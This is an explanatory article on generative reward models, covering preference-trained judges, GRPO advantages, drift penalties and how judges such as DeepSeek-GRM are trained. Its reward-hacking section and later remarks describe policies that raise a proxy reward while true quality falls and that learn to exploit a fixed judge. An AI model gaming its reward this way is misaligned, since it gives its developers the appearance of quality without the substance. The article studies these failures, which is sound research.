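# Generative Reward Models for Tasks Without a Checkable Answer

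## Reinforcement learning when there is no answer key

A generative reward model is a language model that writes a judgement of another model's output. A training program extracts a score from the judgement and uses it as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes its own attempts at a task and shifts toward those that score well. The method matters for essays, advice and conversation, where no program can mark an answer right or wrong.

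Suppose a model is asked how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by 7 but not by 11. A short program can extract the final number from any response and compare it with the correct answer, 130. If the model is instead asked for a 350-word essay on whether towns should close their centres to cars, a program can count the words, but it cannot tell whether the argument holds together or whether anyone would want to read past the first paragraph.

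The integer question is a verifiable task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls a reward verifiable when a program decides it, rather than a person or a neural network that can be fooled. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives the usual formula: the reward is 1 if the extracted answer equals the key and 0 otherwise. The essay is a non-verifiable task. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) treats the quality of such work as a hidden function with no verifier. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the fact that an open-ended request has many valid answers, each of which may satisfy some parts of the request and miss others. For example, two essays can reach opposite conclusions and both deserve high marks.

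Some tasks without an answer key can be recast as games with checkable outcomes. The method in *From RLVR to RLSVR* turns summarising or writing into a game in which players try to identify a spy among them. The program assigned the spy role, so it can check the guesses exactly. But success in the game is only a proxy for good writing. The more common approach is to replace the answer key with a judge.

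### From human comparisons to a number

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. It writes too much for people to grade all of it. For *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question from a pool of about 144,000 questions, so one full pass would need about nine million grades. Developers instead collect a smaller set of human judgements and train a reward model to predict the rest.

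Those judgements are usually preference data, in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI team hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. These labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which gives some idea of how noisy human preferences are.

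To turn comparisons into scores, the team took a language model and added a small output layer that produces one number, r, for each response. This is a scalar reward model. The link between its numbers and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If strength is e raised to the power r, the expression simplifies to

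P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model scores essay A at 2 and essay B at 1. The difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. Training minimises the loss

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

averaged over all the comparisons. If the person did choose A, the loss is about 0.31. If the person chose B, it is about 1.31, and the update pushes B's score up and A's down. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, only differences count: adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. A score of 2 therefore means nothing on its own.

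Such a model can agree with people almost as often as they agree with each other and still have its own biases. OpenAI's larger reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time on news summaries, which were not among its training comparisons, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. But the model was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

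### Learning from a group of answers

Work on generative reward models often uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, to update the policy based on scores. The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the score a response should get. GRPO drops that network and compares each response's score with the scores of the policy's other responses to the same prompt.

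For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, and the reward model scores them all. Each response then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The update raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in responses with a negative advantage. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by moving far from the policy that generated the responses. The method works with any numerical reward, whether it comes from an exact-match program, a scalar reward model or a score at the end of a written judgement.

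If four essays score 4, 6, 6 and 8, their mean is 6 and their deviations from it are −2, 0, 0 and +2. The squared deviations sum to 8, so the variance is 8/4 = 2 and the population standard deviation, the version written out in *FairJudge* (2026), is about 1.41. Dividing the deviations by this gives advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The policy moves toward the essay that scored 8 and away from the one that scored 4, and the two that scored 6 contribute nothing to the update.

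If the judge scored every answer two points higher, the scores would be 6, 8, 8 and 10, and the advantages would stay the same. This is useful because absolute scores from a preference-trained model are arbitrary. But dividing by the standard deviation also means that scores of 5.9, 6, 6 and 6.1 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so a difference that may be only noise in the judge changes the policy as much as a real gap in quality. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division for a related reason. On right-or-wrong tasks, the standard formula gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

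If all four essays score 6, every deviation is zero and so is the standard deviation. The formula is then zero divided by zero, and standard implementations set the advantages to zero. *ExTra* (2026) includes a short proof that the reward part of the update is then zero as well. This happens with an answer key when the whole group is right or the whole group is wrong. It can also happen when a judge gives every competent essay a 7, in which case the policy learns nothing about which one was better.

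### The penalty for drift

Nothing so far stops the policy from moving toward whatever text scores highest, however strange. Many training runs therefore add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single response, the log ratio is the logarithm of the probability the policy now gives it divided by the probability the starting model gave it. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over the policy's own responses.

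In the 2020 summarisation work, the reward became r − β × log(policy probability / starting probability), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy becomes twenty times as likely to produce a particular essay as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the essay's score falls by 0.3. DeepSeek instead put the penalty directly into GRPO's training objective, with a weight of 0.04. The OpenAI team said the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, since there is little reason to trust its scores on other kinds.

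### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving the quality it is meant to measure, or while harming that quality. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes one cause, which it calls Goodhart's law. A designer picks an objective that correlates well with doing the task, but the correlation breaks down when a system optimises the objective strongly.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy reward is hackable with respect to the true reward if there are two policies such that the first scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning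 the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, while the owner values them at 1 and 2. They also proved that, across all policies, including those that act at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank every policy identically. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict, because one such pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable. Whether training would find that pair is an empirical question.

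The OpenAI summarisation team trained policies against an early reward model with varying degrees of optimisation pressure and asked people to grade the resulting summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, people rated them lower than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels to plot reliable curves would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, a tenth of which they held back for testing. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels, then optimised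 policies against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell.

For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d × (α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. (This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty weight above.) The α term is the early gain and the β term is the damage that builds up with distance. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1, so a smaller β allows the policy to travel further before quality declines. Larger proxies had smaller β, while α hardly changed. More comparisons helped too, although below about 2,000 of them the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

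The drift penalty helped less than its popularity would suggest. In these experiments it acted like stopping training early. The gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it, and the gap between proxy and gold was larger with it. Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings, and Lambert holds that a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given distance. Newer evidence tends to support doubts about the penalty. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with a judge that scores without writing out reasoning, and the policies showed similar reward hacking at every weight. A penalty can also do harm. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising the weight to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because it kept the policy close to a starting model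 that was worse than what training would otherwise have reached.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this rise and fall recurs across alignment methods and model sizes. The exact curve is less certain because the gold model is only another reward model, so it can't be used to detect cases where the labels miss what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

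### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. Let M be the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K the KL divergence the policy may spend. In their model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

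√(min(log M, K)).

While K is below log M, the gain grows with the square root of the divergence, which matches the early part of the 2022 curve. Once K passes log M, the data supports no further gain, and more optimisation only risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The drift budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more units of divergence, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 justifies about 6.

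They tested the data side of the law over that same range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The results are therefore strong evidence of sharply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the square root in particular.

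These tests also differ from a training run. Aouad and colleagues picked the best of many sampled responses or reweighted the samples by the proxy's scores. They did not train a policy, and no human supplied the labels. Both scaling studies used scalar reward models, for which the number of comparisons is known. A general-purpose language model can grade an essay without having trained on any preference comparisons, and it is not obvious what M would be for such a judge.

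## How a written judgement becomes a reward

A developer puts instructions for grading a response in the judge's prompt. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) published their full prompt and several complete judgements by DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a 27-billion-parameter judge they trained at DeepSeek. One of these judgements shows every step from a request to a number.

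### One judgement from prompt to score

A user revising for a behavioural neuroscience exam wanted an expansive review that used analogies or metaphors to explain the material. The two responses to be graded both compared the brain to a city. The first covered ten topics and the second covered seven.

The judge's prompt contained the request, both responses and four general criteria, which were instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. Each criterion had bands of points. For example, full adherence to the instructions earned 9 or 10, and adherence with some omissions earned 6 to 8. The judge also had to add criteria suited to the request, give each a weight, analyse the responses step by step and score as strictly as possible. It had to end its output with a whole number from 1 to 10 for each response, in a fixed format that a program could find.

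The judge listed four criteria of its own: depth of the analogies (30%), coverage (30%), clarity (20%) and engagement (20%). In its critique, it called both responses clear and comprehensive but found the second one's analogies deeper and more creative. In the last line, it gave the first response 8 and the second 9. The second response was also the better one according to the benchmark's label. A scalar reward model that Liu and colleagues trained on much the same preference data scored the first response higher, at 0.47 to 0.32.

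In a training run, a short program would extract the 8 and the 9 and pass them to the policy's update. With only these two responses in the group, GRPO would turn the scores into advantages of −1 and +1. It would not use the critique or the criterion weights. The weights add up to 100%, but the judge didn't score individual criteria, and no program computed a weighted average. The judge gave the 8 and the 9 as overall scores after writing its critique. The critique affects the scores only because each token a language model produces depends on the text before it.

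The judge samples its text, so a second run can produce different criteria and scores. In another of the published examples, two responses contained almost identical code for a number sequence, but the first had a bug that added an extra term at every odd position. In one judgement, the judge found a mistake in both responses and scored each 8. In two others, it found the bug only in the first response, and scored the pair 5 and 9, then 7 and 10. Liu and colleagues add up the scores from repeated judgements, which gave totals of 20 and 27. They also shuffle the responses before each judgement, because a judge may favour whichever comes first.

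### Origins

The parts of this procedure came together between 2022 and 2024. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model used written principles to give feedback that had previously come from people. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues popularised prompting an off-the-shelf model to evaluate other models' answers, often by picking the better of two. They called this LLM-as-a-judge.

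Two papers from August 2024 turned judges of this kind into trained reward models. The critique-out-loud models of Zachary Ankner and colleagues write a critique, and an added output layer then produces a score. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, so it needs no added layer. In a second version, the model writes out its check of the answer before it says yes or no.

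One of their examples shows how writing out the reasoning can help a verifier. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and instead pays $10 for Netflix, plus a bundle of two services that normally cost $10 each, with 20% off. The bundle costs $16, so he saves $34. A wrong solution priced the bundle at $8 and concluded that he saves $42. A conventional verifier, which outputs only a number between 0 and 1, gave this solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the $16 price before reaching its verdict and gave the solution 0.0015.

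When a verifier of this type chose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions to grade-school maths problems, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. But Zhang and colleagues tested only maths and text-manipulation tasks with known answers, so their results are weak evidence that a written critique helps with an essay, which has no checkable answer.

### Scalar, semi-scalar and generative designs

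Liu and colleagues classify reward models by their output. A scalar model outputs only a number. A semi-scalar model writes a critique and also outputs a number. A generative model writes only text, and a program extracts the number from it. They combine these three types with either pointwise scoring, which gives each response its own score, or pairwise scoring, which picks the better of two responses.

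| | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Bradley-Terry reward model: one number per response | One number per pair, whose sign picks the winner |
| Semi-scalar | Critique-out-loud model: a critique, then a number from an output layer | Probability of the token that names the winner |
| Generative | DeepSeek-GRM: a score for each response in the text | LLM-as-a-judge: the text names the winner |

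A judge that sees several responses at once, as in the neuroscience example, is still pointwise if it gives each response its own score.

Whether a judge counts as semi-scalar or generative depends partly on the definition used. Liu and colleagues call a judge semi-scalar if its score is the probability of a token. Zhang and colleagues call the same kind of judge generative, because its verdict is a token like any other. *RRC* (2026), a paper on using generative reward models in reinforcement learning, also uses the broader definition of "generative" and describes token probabilities as the typical source of the reward.

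The designs differ in how much they gain from repeated sampling. A scalar model gains nothing, because it gives the same response the same score every time. A generative judge can write a new critique each time, and combining several may correct the errors of any one. When Liu and colleagues used eight samples instead of one, average accuracy across their benchmarks rose by 2.7 percentage points for DeepSeek-GRM-27B but by only 0.3 for a critique-out-loud model built on the same base. That model's critiques varied a good deal, but its scores hardly changed.

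Pairwise judges cannot grade a single response, and their verdicts must be converted into numbers before GRPO can use them, for example by counting how many other responses each response beats. The verdicts may also contradict pointwise scores from the same model. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-3.1-70B judge responses both ways, and the results conflicted for 23.3% of pairs, including cases where the scores tied but the comparison produced a winner. The comparisons were also inconsistent with one another in 15.2% of the small groups of responses tested. For instance, the judge might rate A equal to B and B equal to C but still prefer A to C, a pattern that no set of scores can reproduce.

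### Three ways to read a score

The simplest method is to use the score the judge writes as the reward. This works with any judge, including one that returns only text. The drawback is that responses often tie when the scores are whole numbers.

The reward can also be the probability that the judge assigns to a verdict. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that a judge about to give its verdict assigns 0.6 to "Yes", 0.2 to "No" and the remaining 0.2 to other tokens. The raw score is 0.6. Dividing it by the sum for the two verdicts gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which removes the effect of the irrelevant tokens. On a task with no correct answer, the verdict can be a preference instead. *RRC* describes judges that compare each new response with a reference response, and the reward is the probability that the new one is better. The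 reference is used only for comparison and need not be correct.

The expected score uses the probabilities of all the possible scores:

expected score = Σ x × p(x),

where x is a possible score and p(x) is the probability the judge gives it. Suppose that for essay A the judge gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to scores of 6, 7 and 8. For essay B the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then

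A: 6 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.2 = 6.7

B: 6 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.1 = 6.5.

The most likely score is 6 for both essays, so a judge that always writes its most likely score would rate them equally. But A has the higher expected score. In a GRPO group of these two essays, using expected scores as rewards would give A an advantage of +1 and the other essay −1, instead of zero for both.

That is only an improvement if the 0.2 reflects a real difference in quality. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this on pairs of responses where the preferred one was known. On a scale of 1 to 9, with no written reasoning, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. Among those tied pairs, the expected score picked the preferred response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the probabilities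 contain information about quality that is lost when only the most likely score is used. Across four judges and several ways of asking for a verdict, the expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

Using the probabilities of the possible scores helps less when the judge writes an explanation first. Once it has written, for example, that one response's analogies are deeper, it tends to put nearly all the probability on a single score. For GPT-4o's pointwise scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation fell from about 0.10 without an explanation to 0.04 with one. The uncertainty may remain, but as variation between the critiques the judge could have written. Zhang and colleagues recover some of it by sampling 32 critiques and averaging the probability of "Yes" after each one.

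### Where the information comes from

Reading a judge's score at a finer resolution cannot add knowledge that the judge lacks. Without an answer key, the judge's knowledge about quality has to come from human preferences, written principles and its general training.

Human preferences affect the reward most directly when developers train the judge on labelled comparisons, as Liu and colleagues did. Off-the-shelf judges usually reflect some human preferences too, since most are chat models that developers have already tuned to give responses people like.

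Written principles direct the judge's attention, but they need to suit the request. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own principles before scoring a set of difficult chat comparisons, and its accuracy barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. When they kept only the principles that had led to scores matching the benchmark's labels, accuracy rose to 77.8%. For Gemma-2-27B, a weaker judge, accuracy was 59.1% with no principles, 64.0% with its own, and 68.0% with the filtered ones. The filter used the correct labels for the test comparisons, so some of the gain came from the labels. The experiment is good evidence that helpful principles exist, but not that a judge can find them on its own.

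Using a model's general abilities to judge responses depends on the generation-verification gap, the claim that judging a response is easier than producing one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap by comparing two averages. G is the average quality of a single response from a model, and V(N) is the average quality of the response the model selects after writing N responses and judging them itself. The model has a gap if V(N) is greater than G for some N.

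Motwani and colleagues tested this on short fiction with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Each wrote N stories for a prompt, compared every pair and selected the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then compared the selected story with five others written for the same prompt. The selected stories won more than half the time even when N was 2. Their advantage grew with N and was larger for Qwen3-8B.

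This test used GPT-5.2's judgements as the ground truth, so it shows only that a small model's preferences agree with a large model's. In the training experiment, a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B judged the policy's stories against written criteria, and human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. This suggests that a model can recognise improvements it does not yet reliably produce, at least with some guidance about what to look for.

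### When judging may not be easier

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) argues that people use the same name for at least three different gaps. One is the computational gap, which occurs when a problem's solutions are easier to check than to find. An example is the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but researchers widely believe that finding one is hard in general. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), reward models learned to check such routes accurately without being able to generate them.

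The factual gap is the difference between recognising an answer and recalling it. The aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising good writing and producing it. People can admire prose they could not write, and language models can likewise prefer a stronger model's output to their own. Essays depend heavily on the aesthetic gap, which is also the hardest to test because there is no objective measure of the result.

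A judge's limits are clearer on the facts in essays and advice. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and the models learned to recognise the right answers before they could produce them. But tests of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers suggest that when a fact has had too little coverage, a model can neither recognise nor produce the right answer. When the open models were trained on a new version of a fact, they gave the new answer if asked but accepted both the old and the new answer as correct, so a judge with this problem would give full marks to outdated advice.

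In one of the failures that Liu and colleagues published, the judge could not check the relevant facts. A user had complained that a table of cryptocurrency prices was wrong. One response said it had no live data and explained how to look up the prices, while the other supplied new prices. The judge gave price accuracy the most weight and credited the second response with it, although it could not check any of the prices. It still scored the first response higher, 7 to 5, whereas the benchmark's label favoured the second. The label is open to question, since nothing in the second response indicates where its prices came from.

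Even a real gap may not last through training. Motwani and colleagues measured it on stories from models that had not yet trained against the judge. They warn that a policy can learn to exploit a fixed judge, so a judge that ranks the policy's early stories well may not do so for later ones.

### Judging with a reference answer

When the judge can see a correct answer, its task is to check whether the response matches it. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that receives the question, the last line of the response and a reference answer. It must output only "yes" if the answers match, or "no" if they don't or the response is unclear. Many of the questions came from Chinese college exams, with the multiple-choice options removed. One asks how to classify an activity in which students shower each other with compliments, and the reference answer is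 "self-awareness guidance". A rule that looks for those exact words would reject a correct paraphrase, but a language model can recognise one. On 500 responses, the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, matched those of human graders 92.9% of the time.

Su and colleagues then trained policies with these verdicts as rewards. The best policy answered 31.2% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 24.2% for one trained with the same algorithm and exact matching. Replacing the yes-or-no verdict with the probability of "yes" (as a share of "yes" and "no" together) improved results by 1.5 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the algorithm and the verifier, but brought no consistent gain on school maths.

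The probabilities can also be unreliable. When Qwen2.5-7B served as the verifier without being trained for it, one algorithm produced a policy that scored 10.9%, down from 15.0% before training. Su and colleagues suggest that small models may assign low probabilities to correct answers even when their yes-or-no verdicts are right. With GRPO, the policy scored 27.1% using the same small verifier and 27.0% using the 72-billion-parameter one. This may be because GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group and rescales them, although the GRPO runs also sampled twice as many responses per question.

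This verifier decides whether two short texts mean the same thing. The reference answers to the exam questions averaged about four words, and Su and colleagues do not claim that the high agreement they found holds for long or complex answers. In an earlier preprint of the paper, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) argued that judging without a reference is much harder, because it is like finding the first mistake in a response.

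Liu and colleagues measured how much a reference answer helps one judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B. They gave it pairs of responses to requests with checkable answers, where guessing would score 50%. It picked the correct response 59.8% of the time without a reference and 91.6% of the time with one. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 99.8% on graduate-level science questions, but only from 59.8% to 75.9% on a test of instruction-following, where many different texts can satisfy the same request. An essay on closing town centres to cars allows still more variety, so a single reference answer would probably help a judge even less.

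## How generative reward models are trained

An essay on closing town centres to cars has no reference answer, but a dataset can record which of two such essays a person preferred. When a judge compares the two and picks one, a program can check its choice against that label. Predicting the label is therefore a verifiable task, even though writing the essay is not, so developers can train the judge itself by reinforcement learning.

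During this training, the judge is trained in place of the policy. It writes several judgements of the same pair, and a program compares each verdict with the label. Suppose the label marks essay B as better, and four judgements score A and B 8–9, 8–8, 5–9 and 7–6. If the reward is 1 for scoring B higher and −1 otherwise, the four rewards are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, so GRPO's advantages are the same four numbers. The update makes the text of the first and third judgements more likely, including their critiques, which nobody has checked.

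### What the judge inherits from its labels

The judge is rewarded for agreeing with the labels, so errors in the labels affect what it learns. Random errors do less harm than consistent ones. In OpenAI's summarisation work, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. If labels were right that often and the errors were random, a judge that was always right would get an average reward of 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54, and one that was always wrong would get −0.54. The signal would be weaker, but training would still favour right verdicts. If the labellers consistently favour longer essays, however, the judge gets a higher reward by favouring them too, and collecting more labels with the same bias won't help.

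Labels can also be several steps removed from a human judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) started with LitBench, a dataset of paired Reddit stories written for the same prompt, where the one with more votes counts as preferred. They trained a 32-billion-parameter evaluator on 21,000 of these pairs, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used the evaluator's verdicts as labels for smaller judges. One 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the evaluator 83.2% of the time. If the two models' errors were independent, this judge would agree with the Reddit votes only about 69% of the time (0.79 × 0.832 + 0.21 × 0.168). The votes are also only indirect evidence of quality, since voters were not asked to compare the two stories.

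Some developers try to clean up the labels or preserve disagreement among annotators. Liu and colleagues relabelled part of a public dataset because of quality problems. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on privacy in AI agents, trains a judge to predict whether a response leaks private information, using the fraction of annotators who flagged a leak as the target. If three of four annotators flag a response, the target is 0.75, so the fourth annotator's view still affects training. The project left out labels for omissions because annotators had used them too rarely to give a reliable signal.

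### Learning from good and bad rationales

Before GRPO became common for this purpose, *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) adapted the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), which trains a model on its own successful reasoning. The work started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback, a dataset of 61,000 response pairs with preference labels from another language model.

The judge reads a request and two responses, writes a rationale and picks the better response. A program keeps the rationales that reached the labelled verdict, the judge is trained to reproduce them, and the cycle repeats with the updated judge. Mahan and colleagues call this version STaR-SFT (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning). Their trained judge agreed with held-out labels 67.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the untrained model. Raychev and colleagues had a similar result with their 4-billion-parameter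 judge, which went from 60.0% to 60.7%. Training probably made little difference because the judge could already write the rationales it was imitating, and the filter had removed every example of what to avoid.

STaR-DPO uses the discarded examples. For each comparison, it matches a rationale that reached the labelled verdict with one that reached the opposite verdict. The judge then trains on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model. The loss is

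−log sigmoid(β × (log ratio of the good rationale − log ratio of the bad one)),

where the log ratio compares the probability the judge now gives a text with the probability it gave at the start, and β is a constant. This is the same form as the loss for a scalar reward model, with a log ratio in place of each score. Agreement rose to 73.9%.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. One response is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge chose the longer list because it was more detailed. The STaR-DPO judge also wrote that the short answer lacked depth, but chose it because the user had asked for two species.

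Mahan and colleagues also showed a model the correct verdict and asked it to write a justification. Judges trained on these justifications did as well as STaR-DPO on UltraFeedback, but worse than the untrained model on RewardBench, a benchmark built from other data. The researchers suspect that the justifications were too unlike what the judge would write by itself, so it could imitate them on familiar comparisons but reasoned differently on new ones.

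STaR-DPO learns from batches of rationales collected in advance, whereas GRPO keeps sampling new ones from the judge as it changes. In Raychev and colleagues' test, GRPO raised the same 4-billion-parameter judge's score from 60.0% to 83.2%, while imitating a larger model's reasoning raised it only to 64.7%.

### Self-Principled Critique Tuning

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-GRM-27B, the judge that compared the two neuroscience reviews, with a method called Self-Principled Critique Tuning. Liu and colleagues developed the method after the test in which GPT-4o's own principles barely changed its accuracy, while filtered principles, those that had led to correct scores, raised it. The same happened on a set of instruction-following comparisons, where accuracy was 56.0% with no principles, 55.6% with GPT-4o's own and 57.5% with the filtered ones. The judge therefore needed to learn which principles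 to write. Liu and colleagues had it begin each judgement with its principles, so that one reward trains the principles, the critique and the scores together.

The first stage, rejective fine-tuning, teaches the judge the format and gives it a starting level of skill. An existing model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote three judgements for each request and its responses. Liu and colleagues kept only judgements that scored the labelled best response higher than every other. They also dropped any request for which all three judgements were correct, since it was too easy to teach much.

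For some requests the model almost never produced the right scores, so Liu and colleagues added hinted sampling. They revealed the best response in the prompt, had the model write one judgement, and kept that judgement in the data if its scores agreed with the hint. But the model sometimes took shortcuts in these critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. For example, if the prompt reveals that response B is correct, the model can declare A wrong without finding the mistake in A's algebra. A judge trained on such critiques may learn to assert errors without looking for them. Mahan and colleagues used a similar procedure to produce the justifications in their experiment.

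Liu and colleagues mixed the 186,000 rejection-sampling examples with about 1.07 million general instruction examples. The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO on 237,000 comparisons and single responses, with four judgements per group. The reward is 1 if the judge scores the labelled best response higher than every other response, and −1 otherwise. For a single response to a question with a checkable answer, the judge must give a score of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Before this stage, Liu and colleagues removed items that a smaller model had judged correctly three times out of three. This saves computation, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, and there are none when every judgement is correct.

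The reward depends only on which response the judge scores higher. Scores of 9 and 2 get the same reward as scores of 7 and 6, so the judge doesn't learn how large the gap should be. The gaps still matter when the judge later scores a policy's essays. If three essays score 9, 7 and 6, raising the middle score to 8 changes that essay's advantage from negative to positive, even though the ranking stays the same.

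Liu and colleagues did not use a separate reward for following the output format. They relied instead on a drift penalty with a weight of 0.08, twice the weight in *DeepSeekMath*. When the weight was too small, the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of comparison, such as those about harmlessness, and became biased towards other domains.

Both stages improved average accuracy across four benchmarks, which was 66.1% with neither, 68.8% with rejective fine-tuning alone, 68.7% with reinforcement learning alone and 69.9% with both. Leaving out the principles reduced accuracy with both stages to 67.5%.

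The trained judge's principles also helped another model, GPT-4o. Its accuracy on the difficult chat comparisons rose from 75.9% with its own principles to 78.1% with the judge's, and on the instruction-following set it rose from 55.6% to 58.3%. The earlier filter needed the correct labels for the test comparisons, but the judge produced its principles without them. The gains are small, but they are fairly good evidence that a judge can learn to find useful principles.

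Liu and colleagues tried training without the maths examples, whose labels came from checking answers by rule. Accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 78.3% to 70.4%, although accuracy on easier ones rose by two points. Training on problems with reliable labels may therefore help a judge compare chat responses, at least when the differences between them are subtle.

### Voting and the meta reward model

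A trained judge's scores still vary from one judgement to the next, so Liu and colleagues add up the scores from several judgements. Suppose three judgements give essay A scores of 7, 8 and 6, and essay B scores of 7, 6 and 7. The essays tie in the first judgement, A wins the second and B wins the third, so counting wins would not separate them. Adding the scores gives A 21 and B 20, so A wins.

Adding the scores gives a finer scale, since three scores from 1 to 10 can produce any total from 3 to 30. Each judgement also has its own principles, so voting can include criteria that a single critique would miss. But a one-point lead is weak evidence that A is better, and GRPO can still turn it into an advantage as large as one from a real gap in quality. Voting also can't remove a mistake that appears in every judgement, such as always rewarding length.

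Some critiques are so poor that including them makes the vote worse. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta reward model, to select which judgements to count. It takes the request, the responses and one complete judgement as input, and outputs a single number. They trained it on judgements labelled by the same rule as before: a judgement is correct if it gave the labelled best response the highest score, and incorrect otherwise. The model's scores are used to rank the sampled judgements, and by default the vote counts only the top half.

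In the number-sequence example, where one response contained a bug, the meta reward model gave −15.8 to the judgement with scores of 8 for both responses. It gave 1.3 and 1.7 to the two judgements with the bug identified only in the faulty response. Dropping the poor judgement would change the totals from 20 and 27 to 12 and 19, so the correct response would still win, with a larger share of the points.

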